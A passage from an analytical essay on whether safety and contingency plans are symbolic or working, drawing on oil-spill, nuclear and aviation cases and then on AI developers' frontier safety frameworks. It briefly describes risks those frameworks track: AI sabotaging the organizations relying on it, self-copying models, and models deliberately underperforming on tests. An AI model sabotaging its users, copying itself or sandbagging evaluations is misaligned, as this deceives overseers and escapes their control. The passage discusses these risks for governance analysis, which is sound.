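- The documents become more speculative than functional. Planners write about what they suppose will happen, and the text gives little help to anyone who has to act.
- Assumptions and beliefs seem more real once they have a visible form. A guess that crews will recover half the oil looks firmer as a line in a table.
- People feel a need to solve the problem, and writing the document satisfies that need without solving it.
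- People start managing the document instead of the hazard, and it takes on a life of its own.

In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, Kell recalls an example of the last effect from his years as a construction executive. When he visited one of his company's sites, the staff proudly showed him their folders of safety paperwork. He then looked outside and saw that the edge of a raised deck had no handrail. Falls are among the main causes of serious injury in construction.

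Kell was talking to Ben Hutchinson, the 2022 paper's lead author. Hutchinson's own example is the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine had a ventilation plan that claimed to follow the best international standards. Its gas controls looked sensible and might have reassured a manager who read it, but Hutchinson says the plan could not do what it was supposed to do. He draws on the official inquiry into the disaster, but he chose the mine because it illustrates his thesis. The 2022 paper is theoretical and explains how a safety document could increase danger, but it does not establish how often this happens.

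### Two kinds of decoupling

Hutchinson and his colleagues describe such documents as decoupled from the risks they are meant to manage. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal rules and structures because society expects a proper school, hospital or firm to have them. Because following all the rules strictly could interfere with the work, organizations keep the formal structure but let their staff work in other ways. They also avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. This arrangement can last a long time because it protects the organization's reputation without disrupting its daily work.

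Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where the organization does what its policy requires but the practice has little connection to the goal. They argue that the gap between means and ends has become more common as outsiders demand more accountability. An auditor can usually check whether a company has carried out a procedure, but may have no good way to check whether the procedure makes anyone safer.

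Banking before the 2008 financial crisis is an example of means without ends. In *The artefacts of risk management* (2016), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, recalls that banks and regulators put enormous thought into measuring each bank's solvency. They assumed that the system was sound if every bank was. They paid much less attention to how banks depended on one another for funding, so people could carry out every solvency calculation faithfully and still miss the danger.

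Both gaps existed in Alaska. The failure to protect Sawmill Bay as promised was a gap between policy and practice. The promise to recover half of a huge slick at sea involved the other kind of gap. If Clarke is right about the limits of boom, most of the oil would have escaped even if Alyeska had followed every step on time. Money, training and enforcement can close a gap between policy and practice, but stricter compliance won't fix a plan when nobody knows a method that works.

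### Do symbolic plans make danger worse?

As Guillén complained, Clarke says both that fantasy documents change nothing and that they lower vigilance and make organizations miss chances to learn. Guillén thinks Clarke could have dealt with this problem better by treating the documents as part of an organization's culture as well as tools of persuasion, and then studying how they shape everyday decisions when no disaster occurs.

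Some of the evidence favors the first answer. A plan can weaken prevention only if people who could prevent the disaster believe in the plan. Woodle and Polasek, the two managers who wrote the internal warnings at Alyeska, evidently weren't reassured by the company's plan. The Postal Service had no influence over whether a nuclear war happened, so its plan could hardly have made it less vigilant.

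Alyeska's history offers some evidence that a symbolic plan can do harm by making people overconfident. According to Clarke, the company once had a team dedicated to preparing for and responding to spills. In the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties, apparently because it had grown so confident in the system. State officials also approved Alyeska's plan and, Clarke writes, developed none of their own. (He lists a state contingency plan elsewhere in the report, so he may mean that they had no independent plan for this particular danger.) Still, the confidence could have come from the years without a disaster as much as from the plan. Dekker (2025) argues in *Now playing*, a chapter on what he calls safety theater, that overconfidence in incident-free figures encourages people to keep risks secret. That could happen at a company with no symbolic plan.

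A plan can also increase danger without making anyone less vigilant, by allowing a hazardous activity to start. This exposes people to the hazard even if every employee privately thinks the plan is worthless. Guillén's two alternatives omit this effect because both concern what happens inside the organization afterward. At Shoreham, a more trusting panel of judges could have let the reactor run at full power with the same flawed plan, staff and daily routines. The effect is less certain in Alaska, which depended so heavily on oil that tankers would probably have sailed even with a franker plan, though the state might have demanded more equipment first.

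### The case for promising too much

Companies often announce ideals that they don't yet live up to. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that such talk can help bring about the change it describes. People inside the company can use the stated ideals and values when they make decisions, and employees or outsiders can hold managers to what they said. Critics usually treat this kind of talk as hypocrisy, but if they punished every gap between talk and action, companies might promise only what they already do.

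Applied to disaster plans, this view suggests that an unrealistic plan may be an early stage of a realistic one. The Shoreham case supports this. LILCO had promised it could protect the public, and it wanted its license, so it worked to correct the flaws its first exercise had exposed. If it had admitted that evacuation was impossible, it would not have trained anyone.

*From Iraq to Katrina and Back* (2008) gives the view some further support. It compares planning for occupied Iraq, for New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and for colonial Zanzibar, and concludes that plans can have lasting effects even when they fail or remain partly fictional. This counts against the idea that symbolic plans change nothing. It is weaker evidence about whether they improve safety, since lasting effects can be harmful.

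The theory of aspirational talk fits best when a company admits that it is describing a goal. Alyeska's planners presented the recovery of 100,000 barrels at sea as what would happen, not as something to work toward. Regulators who believed them had no reason to press for improvement, and the company's dedicated response capacity shrank in the decade before the accident. LILCO also overstated what it could do, but opponents disputed its claim and judges could withhold its license. On this evidence, an inflated promise is more likely to improve practice if someone outside the organization can expose the gap and penalize the company for it. Even then, improvement may stop where the known methods stop, as LILCO's did when it came to how residents would behave.

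### What evidence would decide

Disasters are too rare to show what effect these plans have, so researchers would do better to track what an organization can do in the years before and after it adopts one, using its spending, trained staff, equipment and exercise results. If aspirational talk works, the organization's abilities should move toward its promises. If the plan lowers vigilance, its abilities should stagnate or decline while managers and regulators grow more confident. If the plan has no effect, its abilities should develop much as they do in similar organizations without such a plan.

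The researchers would also need to know what people believed at the time. Internal memos and confidential interviews are better for this than public statements, since a manager who privately doubts a plan has good reason to praise it in public. Audits may help less than expected. In his conversation with Kell, Hutchinson says auditors have told him that companies dress up their sites for the day of the visit. Auditors sometimes have to accept that a company technically has what they were looking for, even though they know something isn't quite right.

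To judge a document's effect on permission, one would instead have to find out whether officials would have allowed the activity without it, and on what conditions. Licensing records can show this when officials give their reasons, or when one authority accepts a plan and another rejects a similar one.

No study of this kind exists for Clarke's cases. The closest comparison is between Alaska and Shoreham, since Alyeska's abilities declined after it made its promises while LILCO's improved. But the two cases differed in too many ways for the plans alone to explain the result. Alyeska was already earning money from shipping oil, whereas LILCO could not run its reactor at full power until it had satisfied the judges.

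## How can a symbolic plan be told from a working one before a disaster?

After a disaster, critics can call almost any plan for it a fantasy, because they know which assumption failed and can find it in the plan. If the label fits only plans that have already failed, it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a plan today. This is probably the most serious objection to Clarke's concept.

The outcome of a disaster is also poor evidence of how good the plan was. *Contingency planning for crisis management* (Eriksson and McConnell, 2011) argues that a response can go badly after successful planning or well after poor planning. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) adds that beliefs which look unreasonable to investigators probably seemed rational to people who didn't know what was coming.

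The Shoreham judges and the postal plan's critics in Congress found fault with plans that no disaster had tested, which answers part of the objection. But these cases don't provide a method that someone could apply to other plans.

### Safety work that reveals nothing

The amount of testing and analysis behind a plan can be a misleading guide to whether it would work, and Rae and Alexander explain why. They use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. Their definition has three parts. The activity must be specific, such as one test on one day. Someone must intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety, which rules out safety posters. And it must leave decision makers' beliefs unchanged.

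One of their four case studies concerns the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. In November 2006 the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. But the engineers had tested a development unit instead of the final design, and not at the battery's highest operating temperature. Thales, which designed the surrounding electrical subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis. Boeing relied on Thales, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's work without finding the problem.

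According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the resulting assessment predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in every ten million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. GS Yuasa had also scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, but investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to detect either.

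Sometimes the activity reveals the danger, but people explain the result away. In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether cement had sealed BP's well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, where any later rise would mean the seal was leaking. They tried three times, and the pressure rose each time. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe must be squeezing it, which they called a "bladder effect". They then repeated the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that result even though the drill pipe still showed high pressure. The well blew out the same day, killing 11 people.

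Rae and Alexander concede that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight. To detect them before an accident, they suggest looking for an "absence of changed belief" by asking how often an organization's safety activities lead to significant changes in its designs or operations. This is helpful, but a thorough test of a safe aircraft won't lead to changes either. It makes more sense to ask what the test would have shown if the aircraft had been unsafe.

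Suppose engineers see a 10 percent chance that a design is dangerous, and that a safe design passes a certain test 99 percent of the time. If the test catches 95 percent of dangerous designs, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6 percent. If it catches only 5 percent, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6 percent, though the engineers could write "passed" in their report either way.

Rae and Alexander picked their four case studies from major accidents, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. They offer their explanations as "cautious hypotheses". The conditions they think lead to blindness include a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a focus on compliance, and a lack of time or money to fix any problems the activity might reveal.

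### Six tests

None of these researchers provides a checklist for telling symbolic plans from working ones in advance. The six tests below are new and draw on their work and the cases described so far. Nobody has validated the tests on a sample of plans.

1. Do the estimates come from doing this task, or an easier one? This test rests on Clarke's finding that oil companies carried assumptions about small spills over to large ones. Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that using experts, combining their judgments and applying special techniques to elicit them all increase people's confidence in an analysis. Confidence is not the same as accuracy.
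2. Does the plan assume bad conditions? Clarke criticized Alyeska for its calm seas and perfect communications. Brown and Eriksson go further and call for plans that still give guidance when the organization itself has partly failed.
3. Are the people, equipment and authority in place? The source here is the presidential inquiry into the 2010 Gulf spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which urged regulators to verify that companies can do what they describe in their plans. The Shoreham case adds authority to the list, because an electric company could not give orders like the police.
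4. Has anyone rehearsed the plan and recorded the failures? Clarke complained in 2010 that officials had not required realistic testing of safety equipment. Rae and Alexander's work explains why a rehearsal that nobody can fail is worth little.
5. Has the organization followed the plan when that was costly? This comes from Meyer and Rowan's work on the gap between formal policy and practice, and from Rae and Alexander's hypothesis that people look less hard for problems they would struggle to fix.
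6. Can someone with no stake in approval reject the plan? The Shoreham judges could, whereas in Clarke's account officials in Alaska and the Gulf signed off on fantasy documents and overpromised as readily as the companies did.

A person could ask all six questions before anything has gone wrong.

### Prince William Sound after 1989

The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to new federal and state rules for tankers in the Sound, so Alyeska's old plan can be compared with a later one for the same place. Within two weeks of the accident, Alaska's environmental agency ordered a major revision of the plan, to be ready in 38 days. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whose section on the Sound calls for equipment placed in advance in communities and other strategic locations, escort vessels that can skim oil, and enough trained people to remove a spill of 200,000 barrels or a worst case "to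 the maximum extent practicable".

Federal regulators set deadlines for this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for prepositioned response equipment*, tanker operators must be able, within 6 hours of learning of a spill, to bring in equipment that can recover 30,000 barrels a day and storage for 100,000 barrels. They must be able to bring in equipment to recover another 40,000 barrels a day within 18 hours, and they need storage for 300,000 barrels within 24 hours. In 1989 Alyeska's full emergency crew had taken at least 14 hours to arrive. An Alaska law from June 1990 required the capacity to respond within 72 hours to a spill of 300,000 barrels, somewhat more than the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled.

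The fishers of Cordova bought their own boom in 1989 to protect a hatchery, and they now have an official role in spill response. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a response organization that trains local residents and fishermen from Cordova, four other communities and five hatcheries. *History of the Prince William Sound Tanker Oil Discharge Prevention & Contingency Plan* (Miller, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 400 fishing vessels are under contract to help in a response, and that some hatcheries have protective equipment on site.

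In Alaska the plan is also a permit, and a shipping company that does not follow it breaks the law. The company must renew it every five years, after a public review, and cannot make substantive changes in between without the state's approval. The state can attach conditions, and in 1999 it required simulations and sea trials of tanker escorts at Hinchinbrook Entrance, where the Sound opens onto the Gulf of Alaska. In 2004 it made the companies demonstrate what one combined tug and barge, the *Krystal Sea*, could do in a response, confirm that it had a trained crew, and explain how they would manage if it wasn't available. Exercises also led to amendments to the plan.

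State rules also require planners to identify the conditions, such as bad weather, in which their equipment would stop working, and to say what else they would do to limit the damage. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation describes limits that bar loaded tankers from Hinchinbrook Entrance in winds of 45 knots (about 52 miles per hour) or seas of 15 feet. A loaded tanker also needs an escort vessel and a response tug on its way out. A company that obeys these rules loses time and money on ordinary days, before any spill.

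The Oil Pollution Act also created the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. The council has commented on every renewal and major amendment of the plan since 1995, watched drills and carried out its own technical studies. Miller and colleagues report that text changes or joint working groups resolved many of its concerns. But the council can only advise, and the state decides. In October 2023 the council was still sending the state questions about changes to the plan, according to its own filing.

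This system is much stronger than Alyeska's old one, but it has weaknesses. Miller and colleagues identify two changes to state regulations that loosened the requirements. In 1997 the state declared that any equipment used to meet its response standard counted as the best available technology, which ended such reviews for skimmers and containment systems. In 2004 it let companies prepare for weather that defeats skimmers by naming either prevention measures or methods such as burning and dispersants. The joint working groups have also lapsed, with no new ones since 2012. (The citizens' council commissioned this history, so its authors may be inclined to notice such changes, though they write that their opinions are not necessarily the council's.)

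The larger doubt is about recovering oil, because the federal figures specify what the equipment should be able to do, and no one has compared them with the results of a large spill in the Sound since 1989. The National Commission wrote in 2011 that cleanup technology had improved only incrementally since 1990.

The escorts can be tested more realistically than the response to a 200,000-barrel oil spill, because crews accompany loaded tankers as part of their normal work and can practice with real ships, while no one will spill that much oil for a drill. The citizens' council has still asked whether the escorts could save a loaded tanker in bad weather, but a tug crew can learn a good deal about that in a sea trial.

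### BP's plan for the Gulf

The Oil Pollution Act applied in the Gulf of Mexico as well. BP had a 582-page regional response plan, dated June 30, 2009, and a 52-page plan for the Deepwater Horizon's site. The federal government approved both before BP drilled the well. After the blowout, Associated Press reporters went through both plans, and CBS News published their findings in *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate* in June 2010.

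BP's planners had listed Peter Lutz, a sea turtle expert, as a wildlife specialist at the University of Miami. He had left the university almost 20 years earlier and died in 2005. They gave wrong phone numbers for several marine life specialists in Texas and out-of-service numbers for offices that handle stranded sea mammals. The web address for one of the two cleanup firms on which BP relied led to a defunct page in Japanese. The plan also listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions as sensitive wildlife, though none of them live near the Gulf.

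These mistakes suggest that nobody had used the plan as a working document, although correct telephone numbers would not have stopped the well from leaking. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from a group that represents public employees in environmental agencies, goes further and concludes that no regulator seriously read the plan.

BP's claims about capacity were more serious. The company said its combined response could remove 20 million gallons of oil from the water each day, about as much as leaked in the first six weeks. That is about 476,000 barrels, nearly seven times the 70,000 barrels a day that federal rules require of the equipment held ready in Prince William Sound. A regulator could have asked BP in 2009 where it kept the boats needed to do this. The National Commission found that even the response capacity described in the industry's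 plans "did not exist".

BP was no better prepared to stop the flow. PEER points out that the regional plan contained nothing on handling a deepwater blowout. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes a National Commission staff report that found BP's only tested method was drilling a relief well, which takes a long time.

BP's planners considered a leak about ten times worse than the early June 2010 estimates of the real one, yet they expected clean beaches and no serious harm to fish or birds. A plan can therefore assume a very large spill and still be optimistic about the damage. BP even stated in its regional plan that boom is ineffective in seas above three or four feet, and waves in the Gulf are often higher than that.

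The CBS News article is less fair when it criticizes BP's estimate, made with a computer model, of a 21 percent chance that oil would reach Louisiana within a month. A sheen reached the Mississippi delta in nine days. The model may have been bad, but a single spill can't show that, because events with a 21 percent chance happen about one time in five. Hindsight encourages this kind of criticism, whereas anyone could have raised the objection to the 20 million gallons beforehand.

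BP's spokesman replied that the company had carried out the largest spill response in history and that "many, many elements of it have worked well". He also called the situation unprecedented. But Clarke pointed out at the time that a well in the Gulf had blown out in 1979 and leaked for nearly ten months, and that its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, had also failed.

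In the Gulf, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) reviewed and approved such plans almost alone, sharing only a few with agencies that had relevant expertise, such as the Coast Guard. The public could not comment on the plans or see them even after approval. The National Commission recommended a citizens' council for the Gulf like the one in Alaska. The new council would have access to companies' records, and any company or agency that declined its advice would have to explain why in writing.

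The Sound and the Gulf thus had very different plans under the same federal Act, which suggests that a legal duty to plan isn't enough to produce a working one. Outside review may not explain the difference, though, because Alaska had also recently suffered a disaster, had passed its own strict law, and was planning for tankers rather than a well 5,000 feet underwater.

### Nuclear emergency exercises

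American nuclear plants fall somewhere in between. Each plant must hold an emergency exercise every two years. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant's workers, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates state and local organizations. Both publish their findings. Lochbaum, who was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, considers these exercises very valuable and the surest way to find out whether many separate tasks fit together.

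Lochbaum also thinks the exercises are partly staged. Organizers set the date many months ahead, so none of the main responders is on vacation. They hold the exercise on a weekday during working hours and nearly always finish within a few hours. A real accident could begin at 3 a.m. and last for weeks. Lochbaum suggests sometimes removing one or two of the main responders, delaying others as if they had been asleep at home, and simulating a change of shift after three or four hours.

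His account of a mishap at the Millstone plant in Connecticut shows how a rehearsal can fail to reveal a serious weakness. Two days before a reactor test, the operators practiced several times in a simulator. Each operator had a colleague who would check every step. During the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then turned it the wrong way three more times. The reactor's power, which the test should not have changed, rose by 8 percent.

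Some of the people on duty had missed the rehearsals. A less obvious problem was that the operators had performed their steps correctly in the simulator, so the checkers never had a mistake to catch. Their success in rehearsal was no evidence that they would catch one. This is another example of probative blindness, and a trainer can remedy it fairly easily by telling an operator to make a mistake on purpose.

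### The value of planning together

Exercises also give people practice in working together, which Lochbaum considers part of their value even if the scenario is artificial. Eriksson and McConnell likewise see value in contingency planning, and they warn against expecting too much of planners or rushing to vilify them.

The Gulf spill provides some evidence for this view. According to the National Commission, career emergency staff in the Gulf states had taken part extensively in spill planning, but elected officials had not. The officials knew the system for hurricanes, in which the federal government supports state and local governments without controlling their operations, and wrongly assumed that a spill would work the same way. Some then set up competing structures and tried to direct the response, which made it less efficient. Relations improved as they worked with federal responders.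 The officials might have learned how the spill system worked earlier by attending planning meetings, even if the plans were poor.

This is a reason to keep planning, but not a reason to believe any particular promise in a plan. Officials who know one another will waste less time after a blowout, but they still won't be able to collect 20 million gallons of oil a day.

### Which tests are hard to stage

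The table below applies the six tests to the three cases. Some verdicts are uncertain, particularly those for the nuclear plants, which depend on Lochbaum's account.

| Test | Prince William Sound after 1989 | BP's Gulf plan | US nuclear exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the real task | Yes for escorting tankers, no for recovering a large spill | No for stopping a deepwater blowout quickly | Only of simulated accidents |
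| Bad conditions | Yes, including limits on sailing | A huge spill, but little harm | Few: a weekday, with the main staff present |
| People, equipment and authority | Mostly, with contracts and state checks | Far less than claimed | Yes on the day, less certain at night |
| Rehearsal with recorded failures | Yes, and some led to changes | No realistic test required, according to Clarke | Yes, with published evaluations |
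| Followed at a cost | Required in high winds, though compliance is unknown | No evidence | An exercise cannot show this |
| Independent rejection | The state can reject it, the citizens' council can only advise | Only MMS approval needed | Federal evaluators, who judged Shoreham harshly |

Prince William Sound and the Gulf differ most clearly in their resources and in who could review the plan. Outsiders could have checked both points before April 2010 if they had been allowed to see the documents. The question about experience is more useful for comparing the promises within a single plan. In the Sound, experience supports the promises about escorts more than those about cleanup, and a single grade for the whole plan would hide that difference.

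A company can fake a good answer to most of these questions. It can add a storm to its scenario and still predict an excellent result, much as BP assumed an enormous leak and predicted that birds would be unharmed. It can cite a computer model or a panel of experts in place of experience. It can list boats that are busy elsewhere. Equipment is simple to check, because an inspector can call the listed phone numbers without warning and ask for a boat to be launched.

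Rehearsals are especially easy to fake because the organization being tested often helps choose the date and scenario. The most credible sign of a real rehearsal is a record of failures that led to changes, since an organization gains little by inventing embarrassing failures. A long run of perfect exercises could mean either excellent preparation or easy tests.

Review can also become a formality. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what people already believe and rubber-stamp the result. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. MMS had the power to reject BP's plan, so formal authority is not enough. A more informative test is whether a reviewer has ever rejected a plan or imposed an expensive condition. Independence can also be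 a matter of degree. Alaska's regulators have set tough conditions, but they work for a state that has long depended on oil revenue.

A record of following a plan at real cost is the hardest evidence to fake, because the company has to pay. The size of the cost matters, since an organization could make a small sacrifice and publicize it. A company can also build such a record only if following the plan sometimes costs it money. High winds regularly give tanker companies in the Sound a reason to break the rules, and anyone with access to weather and shipping records could check whether they waited. A company whose plan applies only in a catastrophe may go decades without facing such a choice.

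## What do the AI developers' frameworks promise?

The six tests work best on specific promises, so the wording of the frameworks matters. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to write a framework, and four more have since joined them. In December 2025 METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories were missing from its list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks and revised them several times.

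### The current versions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest known, took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. The policy sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one for the automation of research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

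OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared, but when OpenAI applied the framework to its Astra model that September, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

That version has two thresholds for each danger it covers. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens up unprecedented ones. OpenAI applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be included, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI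 updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI treats some other dangers as subjects for research because it understands them less well or lacks good tests for them. They include AI systems that copy themselves and systems that deliberately do badly on tests. The requirement that dangers be measurable leaves those hardest to measure, which in Katzenstein's terms are uncertainties rather than risks, without thresholds.

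Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The new version adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas, according to a post that the company later updated (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches one of these gets a proportionate assessment before it reaches a Critical Capability Level, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

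| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, as in other Frontier Model Forum members' frameworks |
| One threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "Critical" in cyber: a model can break into many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Critical Capability Level: a model could do severe harm without added safeguards |
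| What must follow | Five lines of safety work, and outside review if the public risk report omits important information | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even during development | A safety case before broad deployment |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board in some cases | The company, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | An internal governance body |
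| Room to depart | A duty to delay in only two situations, both defined by what competitors do | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | Full security benefit depends on the rest of the industry |

The last two entries for Google DeepMind, and the one on safety cases, come from *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. These entries are less certain than those for Anthropic.

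### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the fullest public record, because the company said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The worry behind the threshold is that AI systems that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it.

Anthropic defines two ways of meeting the threshold. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, so that one year brings two years' progress. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of a model grows 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so doubling the rate of progress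 means 81-fold growth in one year. It does not mean that researchers become twice as productive, since doubling the inputs to research need not double its results.

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it excluded the case where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep the overall pace constant or slow it down. It reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

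The definition comes with no fixed test. In February 2026 Anthropic was still using an older threshold for AI research and concluded that its newest model had not crossed it. But Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the newer threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. The evidence was too rough to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depended on judgment.

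Anthropic's judgment changed over two weeks that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three drafts of the company's prospectus. Zinner shares the byline of this newsletter article with a bot, but the article quotes the filings directly. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, dated November 9, it had put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

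Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings is useful because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already done, and a safety decision based on the scores would come too late. But it also leaves outsiders with little to check. METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it could not disclose because of Anthropic's redactions, and the prospectus does not identify the models or say when Anthropic expects them.

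Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has five tasks of its own:

- carry out "moonshot" projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

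Some of this work started before November, and the security projects were under way by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the fourth task in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. It had built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared the system's results with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and only for safeguards against biological weapons, but a goal with a date and a comparison group is much easier to check than a general promise to improve.

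The recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the CEO, and the chance that the models have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard.

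Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to continue. They approve the risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself stop any work. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

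OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks is also less restrictive than it sounds, because OpenAI can still release a model that reaches it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, including during development. On November 5 OpenAI released another model with the same rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* relays OpenAI's claim that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI intends the model for researchers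 who fix such flaws, which is a reasonable use.

### Procedures, outcomes and restraint

It helps to sort what the developers promise into three kinds. They promise procedures, such as testing a model and publishing the results. They promise outcomes, such as a sufficiently low risk. And they promise restraint, meaning that they will not train or release a model unless certain conditions hold. (This division is new and borrows from no published source.)

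Anthropic's current policy consists mostly of procedures. The company will publish a risk report every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and let staff report violations anonymously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as Anthropic's reporting schedule. Others are worded more loosely. OpenAI says only that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group.

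A company can follow its promised procedures perfectly and still be unsafe, which is an example of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. Anthropic will pay an outside firm to check its compliance about once a year, but it openly states that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

OpenAI mainly promises an outcome. Under the 2025 version of its framework, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, a system that reaches the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical system must also have them during development. Google DeepMind decides explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. It claims less for its protocols in its framework than on its website. In the framework, the company writes that they aim "to address severe risks". On the website, in *Frontier safety*,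 it says they "ensure" that its most advanced models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and in line with human values. Nobody currently knows how to ensure that models remain in line with human values, and a member of the public is more likely to read the website than the framework.

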